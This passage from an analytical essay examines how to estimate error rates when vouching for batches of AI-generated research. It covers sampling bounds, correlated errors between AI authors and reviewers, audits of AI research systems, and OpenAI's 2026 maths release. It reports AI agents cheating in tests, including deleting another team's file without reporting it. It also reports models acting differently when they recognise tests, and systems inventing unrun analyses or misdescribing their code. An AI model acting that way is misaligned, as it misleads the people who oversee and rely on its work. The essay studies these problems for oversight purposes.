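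That overall figure would poorly predict the rate for any one source. Claim-level rates ranged from 0.4 to 53.6 percent, and the share of papers with at least one fabrication ranged from 10.0 to 81.5 percent. The lowest rates came from FARS, the newest system in the study, which suggests that an old record can overstate a newer system's error rate as well as understate it. But the 10 percent for FARS is only three papers out of 30. If those 30 were a random sample, the true share could be as high as 24 percent at 95 percent confidence.

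The error rate also depends on whether fabrications are counted by claim or by paper. An older system called AI Scientist had fabrications in under 14 percent of its claims, and another, MLR-Agent, had them in more than half, nearly four times the rate. But 43.3 percent of AI Scientist's papers contained a fabrication, compared with 50.0 percent of MLR-Agent's, a difference of two papers in samples of 30. Someone who vouches for whole papers therefore can't simply use a rate measured by claim.

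Cheating by AI agents varies even more between models. The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. At the other end of the range, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Knowing the developer does little to help predict the rate, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0 percent of runs.

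Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1 percent on a measure of shortcuts in agent tasks and its Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, so behaviour can change a lot with a small change in version number. Both figures have wide margins, however, and the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, according to Faisal. Shortcuts in agent tasks also may not track errors in research papers. Gray Swan scores the same models on other hazards, and Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

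Even if the system doesn't change, its error rate depends on what it is writing about and what kind of statement it is making. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that analyses data and searches the literature to produce scientific reports. Scientists judged 102 statements from its reports and found 79.4 percent accurate. Accuracy was 85.5 percent for statements about data analysis and 82.1 percent for statements about the literature, but only 57.9 percent for statements that combined or interpreted findings. If half the statements in the next reports were of this last kind, and the rest were split evenly between data analysis and literature, the overall error rate would rise from 21 to about 29 percent without any change in the system. Sampling each type of statement separately would guard against this.

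Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, also found differences between tasks. They audited research records from their own system, XCIENTIST, and three others. The research covered memory for AI agents, traffic forecasting and neural networks for physics problems. They checked whether each claim matched the sources, code or experiments behind it. In the memory study, 10.0 percent of AI-Scientist-v2's conclusions either did not match its experiments or could not be verified against them, compared with 47.6 percent in the physics study.

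### The effect of who checks and how hard

The audit by Wang and colleagues also shows how much a measured rate depends on the checker's effort. The first pass worked to a fixed budget and left 7.2 percent of XCIENTIST's records unverifiable, against 41.8 to 58.6 percent for the other systems. An unverifiable claim is not necessarily wrong; the auditor may just lack the file that would settle it. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence on the 198 unresolved records. Adding up their counts gives the following:

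| System | Records | Unverifiable at first | Mismatches confirmed at first | Mismatches after the wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 26 (7.2%) | 3 (0.8%) | 4 (1.1%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 56 (50.5%) | 1 (0.9%) | 9 (8.1%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 65 (58.6%) | 6 (5.4%) | 16 (14.4%) |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 51 (41.8%) | 7 (5.7%) | 23 (18.9%) |

On the first pass, EvoScientist looked about as accurate as XCIENTIST. The wider search raised EvoScientist's confirmed rate ninefold, although its work had not changed. Most of the unresolved claims turned out to be supported (22 of XCIENTIST's 26 and 113 of the other systems' 172). When people reviewed 20 selected records, they changed six of the automated labels, partly because they found further evidence.

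One system's own developers made this comparison, and each system was audited on its own claims, which differed in content. Wang and colleagues caution that the records don't come from independent research runs, so the percentages don't estimate how often each system goes wrong in general. The clearest result is that XCIENTIST kept better records, which makes its work easier to vouch for whether or not it makes fewer mistakes.

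Chen and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the checker. They ran two coding agents on the same 30 papers and had human experts review every fabrication the agents reported. The experts confirmed 142 of Claude Code's 144 reports and 270 of Codex's 337. Chen and colleagues used Claude Code for the full study because it raised fewer false alarms. They did not measure how many fabrications it missed, but Codex's count suggests that it missed many and that 21.2 percent is therefore too low. AI reviewers that mainly read the papers' text did far worse. Their reviews of AI-authored conference submissions raised concerns about only 13.8 percent of the fabrications that Claude Code had found.

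A falling error rate could mean that the papers have improved, or that the checker has less time or less skill. To tell these apart, the signer could have the current checker reread some papers from an earlier batch without seeing the earlier verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the checking standard has changed, and the two batches' error rates are not comparable.

### Rates from tests and rates from finished work

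Gray Swan and AISI measured behaviour in tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. OpenAI acknowledges in its report on GPT-6 Astra that the model's ability to recognise tests limits what its alignment evaluations show about behaviour elsewhere. If a model cheats less when it detects a test, its benchmark score will understate how often it cheats in ordinary work. AISI also treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor it used to find cheating may have missed some cases.

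A random sample of finished papers avoids the problem of test awareness. The papers already exist when the signer draws the sample, so the system can't improve the chosen ones.

The problem returns when the signer uses that sample to forecast the next batch. Suppose the first batch was good partly because the system had signs that someone would read its work. If the signer then decides to accept later batches without reading them, and the system can detect this, that decision may change the error rate even if nobody has updated the model or its prompts.

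### Human research teams change too

One could object that no human team would meet this standard. Human error rates also change as researchers leave, laboratories take up new topics and people get tired, yet directors still vouch for their groups' results. If an unstable error rate means that no one can vouch for AI-generated research, the same would seem to apply to human research.

The premise of this objection is right, and auditors accept it. AS 2201 describes internal control as subject to "lapses in judgment and breakdowns resulting from human failures". Auditors therefore sample manual work again instead of trusting last year's tests of the people involved. Under the same standard, when a company relies on an outside firm for part of its accounting, the auditor may have a report on tests of that firm's controls. If significant time has passed since those tests, the auditor has to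 ask about later changes, such as changes in staff. A signer can likewise respond to an unstable AI error rate by drawing a new sample instead of relying on old ones.

Fatigue and staff turnover don't affect a fixed version of a model, so 700 papers that it writes in two weeks with the same prompts could be more uniform than 700 papers that dozens of researchers write over ten years. A signer who can confirm from reliable logs that the papers share a model version, prompts and tools has a better case for combining samples than one who knows only that the papers came from the same laboratory.

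Human teams usually change a little at a time. Suppose ten researchers each write the same number of papers and get 2 percent of them wrong, and a newcomer who gets 20 percent wrong replaces one of them. The team's error rate rises to 3.8 percent. But if an update raises a model's error rate from 2 to 20 percent, the higher rate applies to every paper it writes from then on, and a batch of 700 would contain about 140 flawed papers instead of 14.

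## Errors that are linked to one another

When an update makes a model worse, the extra mistakes in its later papers share a cause. Premise 3 rules out such linked errors only if they would defeat the check, and whether they would depends on what links them.

Some errors share a cause. If an AI system habitually drops incomplete records from its data, the mistake can appear in any paper whose data had gaps, even if none of those papers cites another. Other errors spread when a paper uses a wrong result from another paper, which leaves its conclusion unsupported even if its own reasoning is sound. A checker can also share the producer's weaknesses and accept a flaw for much the same reason that the producer made it.

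These kinds of correlation need different remedies. A shared cause or a dependence affects where in the batch the flaws lie, so the signer may be able to address it by drawing the sample differently. That can't fix a shared blind spot, which affects whether anyone notices the flaws.

### The OpenAI release of October 2026

The closest real counterpart to the invented batch is the set of mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted on 6 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and that the 722 posted manuscripts fall into 372 families of results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Many of the proofs came with a computer-checkable version. OpenAI warned that some of the others could have issues,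 and promised to fix these quickly and keep every earlier version public.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that two dependent papers used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 14 others had needed repairs by 10 October, which they considered normal for frontier mathematics. The number of retractions was still three on 12 November, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about computer-checked mathematics.

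The withdrawals are a small, clear example of dependence. Someone who checked one of the two dependent papers but took the construction as given might have found nothing wrong.

The release contains other such chains. One 62-page paper is about whether any algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the release, both of which Leech and colleagues marked as unconfirmed. Four other papers in the release cite a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function. That case is less worrying because the zeta paper came with a computer-checked proof, and a paper can cite a result without relying on it.

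The papers also have a common origin. According to Constantin, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every one came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Seven hundred papers by human mathematicians would come from hundreds of people with different training and weaknesses, but here one flaw in the model could cause similar errors in geometry, logic and computer science, even in papers that don't cite one another.

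### Why the counts are not an error rate

Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4 percent, and adding the 14 repairs brings the figure to 2.4 percent. Neither figure estimates how many of the manuscripts were wrong, because nobody drew a random sample. Readers could pick the papers that interested them, and famous problems attract more scrutiny than obscure ones. The counts also don't include how many papers somebody had read carefully. If that number was 100, the 17 faulty papers would be 17 percent of those read. If people had read all 722 and noticed half the faulty ones, the true share would be nearly 5 percent.

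It is also unclear what to count. The three withdrawn manuscripts share one mistake, so they could count as three flawed papers or as a single error. A repair could fix anything from a missing case in a proof to a misprinted formula, and a signer might or might not regard the original as flawed.

The withdrawals show that at least three of the 722 manuscripts were unsound when OpenAI posted them. A random sample of 60 would have had about a 23 percent chance of including at least one of those three, and about a 78 percent chance of including at least one of the 17 papers that were withdrawn or repaired.

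The model produced something to post on roughly 9 percent of the problems (372 of 4,000), which isn't an accuracy rate either. Most attempts led to nothing, so some filter had to separate the successes from the failures. Suppose, for illustration, that this filter passed every real success and also 1 percent of the failures. About 37 of the 372 results, or one in ten, would then be false, because there were more than 3,600 failures. The false results would also have something in common, since they would all be errors that the same filter missed.

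### Reading whole families

A signer vouching for 700 papers might prefer to read them grouped by problem. Papers on the same problem share definitions and background, so the tenth takes less effort than the first. But if they also tend to share flaws, the later papers in each group add less information.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. Score each paper 1 if it is flawed and 0 if it is sound, and call the variance of that score σ². The total score of m unrelated papers has variance mσ². If every two papers in a family have correlation ρ, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ², so the variance of the total becomes

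mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

Dividing this by mσ² gives

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the batch consists of 70 families of ten papers, and the signer draws six families at random and reads every paper in them. Suppose also that ρ is 0.5, a strong link: if 5 percent of all papers are flawed, each sibling of a flawed paper has a 52.5 percent chance of being flawed too. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 60 papers are equivalent to 60/5.5, or about 11, independent ones. If all 60 are clean, the upper bound on the share of flawed papers is roughly 24 percent at 95 percent confidence, compared with just under 5 percent if the papers were independent.

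That bound is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an estimate, not the chance of a clean sample. The extreme case, where ρ is 1, can be calculated exactly. Each family is then either entirely flawed or entirely sound, so the signer has in effect drawn 6 items from 70. Finding all six clean rules out 27 or more flawed families, but not 26, so as many as 260 of the 700 papers could be flawed.

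A random sample of sixty papers from the whole batch doesn't have this problem, because its bound of 32 holds however the flaws are arranged.

Families in the OpenAI release are much smaller than ten, averaging about two papers each. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists 73 papers in 40 families for theoretical computer science and 50 papers in 37 families for combinatorics. With two papers in each family and the same ρ of 0.5, the design effect is only 1.5, so 60 readings give as much information as 40 independent ones. A signer could reasonably accept that loss if reading related papers together made it easier to notice when one undermines another. The 0.5 is an assumption, however, and estimating ρ for AI-generated research would require a batch in which somebody had already found a fair number of the flaws and recorded which papers they were in.

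### One faulty lemma and forty papers

Suppose one paper in the batch presents a false lemma as proven, and 40 other papers rely on that lemma but contain no mistakes of their own.

The chance that a random sample of 60 contains the source paper is 60/700, or 8.6 percent. The chance that it contains at least one of the 41 affected papers is

1 − (640/700 × 639/699 × … × 600/660) ≈ 97.7 percent

On average the sample contains three or four of them. So the signer will almost certainly have an affected paper on the desk and will very probably not have the one with the mistake in it. What happens next depends on whether the reader of a dependent paper goes back to the lemma and checks it. If readers do this for only some of the dependent papers, and always recognise the mistake when they look, the chance of finding it is as follows:

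| Dependent papers in the sample whose reader checks the lemma | Chance that the signer finds the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 35% |
| Half | 85% |
| All | 98% |

Even occasional checking helps a great deal, because each dependent paper is another opportunity to find the same mistake.

The signer has to decide what counts as a flawed paper before reading anything. If a paper is flawed whenever its conclusion lacks support, this batch has 41 flawed papers, more than the 32 that a clean sample leaves possible. If a paper is flawed only when it contains a mistake of its own, the batch has one. The bound is valid only for the standard the readers applied, so a signer who reads 60 papers by the narrower standard and finds no flaws has no basis for attesting that at most 32 papers have unsupported conclusions.

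Applying the broader standard takes longer. Suppose every paper relies on two others from the batch, as the paper on solutions in fractions does, and each takes a day to read. Checking a paper together with its sources then takes three days, so the signer can check only 20 papers in the time it would take to read 60. If all 20 are clean, the upper bound is about 14 percent. This somewhat overstates the problem, since a lemma shared by forty papers needs to be read only once, and a reader can sometimes check the relevant part of a source without working through all of it. Still, the case for reading 60 papers rests on an estimate of a day per paper, which assumes that each paper can be judged alone.

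Papers in a batch can also share errors that come from outside it. All 700 may rely on a published theorem that turns out to be false, or on a dataset with a corrupted column. Human researchers also trust published results, and nobody expects them to re-prove everything they cite. But when papers in a new batch cite each other, the cited paper may be only a few hours old and unread.

### What a single find is worth

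Links between errors can also help the signer. Suppose 41 papers in a batch are wrong, and readers recognise the problem in each one they sample. A random sample will on average contain three or four of them, whether they fail because of one lemma or for unrelated reasons. If the reasons are unrelated, the signer has three or four papers to fix and knows that there are probably many more, but not where they are. If one lemma is responsible, the signer can search the batch for every paper that uses it and find all 41. For example, a single sign error was enough to identify the three papers that OpenAI withdrew, all within a day of posting them.

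An auditor benefits in the same way from tracing a misstatement to a clerk's misunderstanding, because the auditor can then look up every payment the clerk handled.

A widespread shared cause of errors is especially easy to catch, provided that readers can see its effects. If a habit spoils 30 percent of the papers, the chance that a random sample of 60 contains no example is less than one in a billion. Habits that appear only in unusual conditions are harder to catch. Suppose that the system mhandles one rare type of data incorrectly and that ten papers use it. A sample of 60 has only about a 59 percent chance of including at least one of those papers. But a signer who finds one can then find the other nine by searching for that type of data.

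How much one known error helps in finding others linked to it depends on whether the link can be traced. Citations record most cases where one paper depends on another. A faulty line of code is also easy to search for, if the system kept its code. A tendency to claim slightly more than the data support can't be searched for in the same way, and a signer who notices it in one paper learns only that the other 699 are suspect. That might be a good reason not to sign, but it doesn't identify which papers are bad.

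The benefit also requires somebody to diagnose the cause. If the person signing off only corrects a sign error in one paper and moves on, they lose most of that benefit.

### Checkers that fail on the same cases

So far we have assumed that a careful reader can see a flaw when looking at it. If one reader can't, a natural safeguard is to add a second reader. The value of doing so depends on whether the two readers miss different flaws, and software engineers tested a very similar assumption in the 1980s.

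In multiversion programming, separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each answer. If two versions each failed on one input in 1,000, and failed independently, they would fail together on only one in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

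Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 130 joint failures, roughly a tenth of the actual number. Some of the students had made the same mistake without consulting each other. For instance, several compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers.

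The experiment shows that people who work separately can't assume their errors are independent. The factor of ten doesn't carry over to other work, because it comes from one small program written by students. A second version may still be useful, since joint failures were rare.

They don't need to have had the same teacher, either. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, had already explained how it can happen. Let θ be the chance that a separately written version fails on a given input. It is higher for some inputs than for others, simply because some are harder. The chance that two versions both fail on a random input is the average of θ², and

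average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

The same formula applies to two people, or two AI systems, reading papers for flaws. Suppose 80 percent of flaws are easy, so that each checker notices them 95 percent of the time, and 20 percent are hard, so that each checker notices them 20 percent of the time. Either checker alone notices 80 percent of all flaws. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. In fact they both miss

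0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13 percent

Nearly all of these are hard flaws. A third checker of the same quality reduces the figure only to about 10 percent, whereas it would fall to 0.8 percent if the checkers' errors were independent.

People who build proof-checking software face this problem now. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that users of the proof language Lean are strongly advised to run important proofs through several separately written checkers, in the hope that a bug in one won't be in the others. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and for a time they found more in both Lean's own checker and the alternatives. One response has been to choose the differences between checkers deliberately. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a pair of checkers that use the same method but run on different underlying software. A formal proof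 covers the method, and the two sets of software are very unlikely to have the same bug. This is a better argument than counting checkers, because it is clear which fault each difference is supposed to catch.

### Errors that language models share

AI reviewers are the obvious way to read the 640 papers that the signer can't. Two papers from 2025 give reasons to doubt that the precaution of using a reviewer built by a different company than the AI author provides much independence.

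Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a task screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

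Raw agreement is a poor measure for this purpose, because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Their full measure also uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options, but a simpler version shows how it works. Suppose two models are each right on 90 percent of four-option questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 81 percent of questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 0.3 percent, for an expected agreement of 81.3 percent. If they actually agree on 90 percent, their similarity is (0.900 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A similarity of 0 would mean that their errors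 were unrelated, and 1 would mean that they always gave the same answer.

Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy, and that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. This is uncomfortable for a signer, because the best model available to review the research is also likely to have the most in common with the best one available to write it.

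This evidence has limits. Both papers rely heavily on multiple-choice questions, where some wrong answers are more tempting than others and the answer key itself is occasionally wrong. If the key is wrong, two excellent models will give the same correct answer and the test will count it as a shared error, which could account for some of the rise in similarity among the most accurate models. Research papers are also much longer than exam answers and can go wrong in more ways. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones in both papers, and a figure such as 60 percent shouldn't be applied to the newer models without a new measurement. Even so, independence isn't a safe assumption, and anyone who relies on it should have measured it.

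The problem gets worse if the author has already checked its own work, as a careful AI system might before it releases a paper. Suppose a batch of drafts contains 100 flaws of the kinds in the earlier example, 80 easy and 20 hard. The author reviews the drafts and removes 76 of the easy flaws and 4 of the hard ones, which leaves 4 easy and 16 hard flaws in the finished papers. A reviewer who finds the same flaws easy and the same flaws hard will notice about 7 of those 20. That reviewer would have caught 80 percent of the flaws in the drafts, but catches only 35 percent of those in the papers that the signer has to vouch for.

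A reviewer with different weaknesses would do better. If the flaws the author finds hard were no harder than any others for this reviewer, it would still catch 16 of the 20. Both reviewers catch 80 percent of flaws in ordinary drafts, so a signer can't tell them apart by their accuracy scores. Testing each reviewer on known flaws that the author has missed would distinguish them.

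## Errors unlike those human researchers make

Premise 4 is about errors that nobody is looking for, as distinct from errors that a reader examines but misses because of weaknesses shared with the author. The usual check on research is careful reading by an expert. That procedure developed around the mistakes people make, and it may have no step that would reveal the mistakes of an AI system.

An unfamiliar error, as the term is used here, is one that no step in the usual checking procedure would reveal. Such an error can be both common and glaring. Anyone can discover in a minute that a cited paper doesn't exist, but a reviewer who has never known a colleague to invent one has little reason to look up all forty references. Rare and subtle errors are different because the usual checks can reveal them. If one paper in 700 has a slip in its algebra, a larger sample is more likely to include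 that paper, and a reader who works through the algebra can find the slip. A subtle error is hard to see, but it lies where the reader is already looking, so a better reader has a better chance of finding it.

### What readers infer from the parts they check

Nobody can check everything in a paper in a day. Readers follow the main argument, test the hardest steps and see whether the tables agree with the text. They take on trust that the references exist, that the experiments took place and that the code does what the method section describes. In effect, they spot-check the paper and rely on an unstated inference to cover the rest. If the paper looks careful and the hard parts are right, its author is probably competent and conscientious, and so probably got the easy parts right too.

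This reasoning is sound for people because some authors are more careful than others, and getting the hard part right is evidence that an author is careful. Suppose 80 percent of authors are careful. They get the hard part right 95 percent of the time and make an easy mistake in 2 percent of their papers. The careless 20 percent get the hard part right only 20 percent of the time and make an easy mistake in 30 percent of their papers. Across all papers, 7.6 percent contain an easy mistake. Among papers that get the hard part right, 95 percent have careful authors, so only 3.4 percent contain an easy mistake.

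If one model wrote all 700 papers, there are no careful and careless authors to tell apart. If the model gets something easy wrong in 7.6 percent of its papers, regardless of how well it handles the hard part, checking the hard part doesn't change that rate. A correct hard part would still be some evidence that the easy parts are correct if certain runs went badly throughout, but the signer would need evidence that hard and easy mistakes occur together in that system's work.

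Human and AI errors also arise in different ways. A person who reports an experiment that never happened has to decide to lie, whereas a language model can write a false reference as fluently as a true one. A person who wrote an algorithm can usually describe it, but in some research systems the agent that writes the paper has no information about how the code works.

### Schneier and Sanders on AI mistakes

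Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argued in general terms that this kind of inference fails for models. In their view, AI mistakes differ from human ones in how strange they are, rather than in how frequent or severe they are.

Their argument starts from four features of human error that help a checker. People tend to go wrong at the edge of their knowledge, which suggests where to look. Their mistakes cluster, so one error in calculus suggests others. They make more mistakes when tired or distracted. And when they don't know something, they often say so.

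Schneier and Sanders argued that, unlike human errors, language models' mistakes come at seemingly random times and spread evenly across topics. A model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to claim that cabbages eat goats. Models also don't get tired, and they express as much confidence when wrong as when right. Safeguards designed around human error, such as counting the instruments after surgery, therefore won't be enough, and AI will need safeguards of its own.

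The essay supports these premises with examples rather than measurements, and later evidence supports some better than others. The point about confidence has held up well, since an invented reference looks just like a real one. The claim that mistakes are spread evenly has held up poorly. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that all of them invented references, at rates from 14 to 95 percent. The rate rose from 27.6 percent for publications dated 2000 to 98.75 percent for those dated 2025, and the models were more likely to make up less prominent works. This pattern looks very much like an edge of knowledge, though not where a reader would expect one, because a human specialist probably knows last year's papers better than those of 2000.

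Schneier and Sanders also acknowledged that models and people make some similar errors. For example, rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it can change people's answers to opinion polls. Their argument is best read as a warning that experience with human authors is a poor guide to where a model will fail, which is enough to put premise 4 in doubt.

### Audits of AI-written papers

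The most direct test is in *ScientistOne* (2026), where Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues audited 75 papers by five AI research systems, including their own, also called ScientistOne. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as moving data cheaply between cloud providers. A fixed program scores solutions to each problem, so they could rerun the submitted code and compare the score with the one in the paper. They also looked up every reference and compared each paper's method section with its code.

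| System | References that don't exist | Scores that reproduced | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScientist | 42 of 201 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 21 of 222 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 196 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 0 of 337 | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

DeepScientist is the clearest case in which a reader who tested the hard part and trusted the rest would have been badly wrong. Its best solutions beat the published human results on all five problems, and all but one of its scores reproduced. But 21 percent of its references didn't exist, and two-thirds of its method sections described something other than what its code did.

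In one paper, AutoResearchClaw reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 1. It had presented an internal quantity as the benchmark score. The paper was internally consistent, and its baseline of 1,537,927.99 was measured the same way, so only someone who knew the benchmark's scale would have noticed the error. Another of the system's papers described an algorithm called "STAR" with a compact encoding of conflicts and a fast way to estimate costs. The submitted code had neither, although it scored within 3 percent of the figure in the paper.

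All five systems used the same underlying model, so the differences in their references come from how developers built the systems. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher relied on the model's memory for references, while the two systems that invented none used database searches. AutoResearchClaw's three bad entries all came from one mistake in a list its developers compiled by hand, which gave a real paper the wrong title. A signer can therefore learn something about a system's likely errors before reading its papers by asking how it gets its references.

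Meng and colleagues overstate slightly when they say that evaluations that look only at presentation cannot detect such failures, since the automated reviewer they used accepted only 9 of the 75 papers. But its most common complaints were about missing comparisons and narrow tests, which a human reviewer might also raise about a weak human paper. People confirmed the flagged scores and references, but nobody measured how many failures the audit missed. AI Scientist-v2 did poorly on methods partly because it was a bad fit for the problems.

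In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) compared three papers by their own system with its code and results. The papers had no invented references, and the main results were real. But some described ablations (tests that remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes) or other supporting analyses that the system had never run, even though it had been explicitly told not to do this. Readers seldom check such analyses, and Miyai and colleagues warn that even human reviewers might miss the inventions. Some of the papers that an AI reviewer had scored higher contained more false numbers and claims.

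During development, the same system also produced false gains that an expert would spot at once in the code. One task was to tell images of known classes from images of unknown ones. By convention, the test program feeds in batches that are all known or all unknown. The system adjusted each image using statistics from its whole batch, which leaked information about the right answer into the score. Someone who read only the finished paper might see an ordinary improvement.

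The most recent audit found few such inventions. *SCIENTIST CREW* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) had two people check five finished papers by hand, two from the paper's own system of 30 specialist agents and three from a single AI agent. They found one wrong number out of 618. All 78 references were sound, and one of 82 citing sentences was only partly supported by its source. The remaining errors were claims that went beyond what the study had tested. One abstract said that label noise (wrong labels in the training data) "lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one such classifier, logistic regression.

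The auditors found five overreaching sentences among 179, and four of the five papers contained at least one. Human researchers overreach too, so a careful reader already knows to look for it. Five papers from small studies can't show that AI errors in general are becoming more like human errors, but they do show that unfamiliar errors aren't inevitable. Anyone signing off on a system's research needs to find out which kinds of errors that system makes.

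### Invented references in published papers

Published papers offer a much larger test of whether ordinary review can catch an unfamiliar error. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to real publications. Some references failed to match even before language models, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they used that earlier failure rate as a baseline and attributed the excess to AI. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, a server for social science and law. They projected 146,932 invented references for 2025 across the four collections they studied.

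Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references, which makes them hard to find with a spot check. If 2 of a paper's 40 references are invented and a reader looks up three at random, the chance of hitting at least one is about 15 percent. Existing filters also missed most of them. An estimated 78.8 percent of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, and 85.3 percent of those in a set of biology preprints were still there in the journal version.

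A stricter count gives far lower numbers. Topaz, Roguin and colleagues found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers, out of 97.1 million references they could verify, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

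By contrast, Zhao and colleagues estimated that PubMed Central, the same archive, gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found there in just over three years. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team could count. Topaz and colleagues left out references without a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper would rarely have, and Practical Neurology notes that they didn't measure how many fakes they missed. Zhao and colleagues' estimate may be too high, because they treated the whole excess as invented. The trend is more certain than the level, because both counts rise most steeply from mid-2024.

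Neither rate carries over to research that an AI system wrote alone, since many of these papers presumably had human authors who used AI for part of the work. *From existence checking to semantic auditing* points out that paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, were inventing references long before language models. But *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* suggests that human researchers rarely do so. Reviewers could skip checking that references existed because those of honest authors almost always did.

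A signer also has to decide whether one invented reference makes a paper flawed. Two former medical journal editors wrote in The Lancet that such papers should be retracted, while Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be enough when the reference is incidental. In that audit, 91 percent of the affected papers had only one or two invented references.

### Human papers are not a clean baseline

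AI systems also make familiar mistakes. The sign error behind OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts is a mistake any mathematician might make, and readers who work through a proof already look for such errors.

Human researchers make plenty of objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated tables. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for them in 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2 percent of papers. Just over half were mathematical. Most were minor, but between 24 and 36 percent of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might affect how a reader interprets or uses the results.

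People confirmed 263 (83.2 percent) of the 316 mistakes they reviewed from the checker's reports, and the checker found 60 percent of the mistakes that the researchers had planted in other papers. If both rates held for the whole sample, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.6). AI writing tools can't explain the baseline error rate, because papers from one of the conferences already averaged 4.1 mistakes in 2018, years before ChatGPT.

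This is a good reason not to hold AI-generated research to a standard of perfection that human research has never met. It has less bearing on premise 4, which concerns the kinds of error rather than their number. A reader who expects the usual algebra mistakes will still be unprepared for an algorithm that doesn't exist. The GPT-5 checker looked for mistakes visible in the paper itself. It didn't check whether the experiments took place or whether the code matched the method, and the audit by Meng and colleagues included no human papers. These studies therefore can't show how much more often AI systems make such errors than humans do.

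### Accidental and deliberate errors

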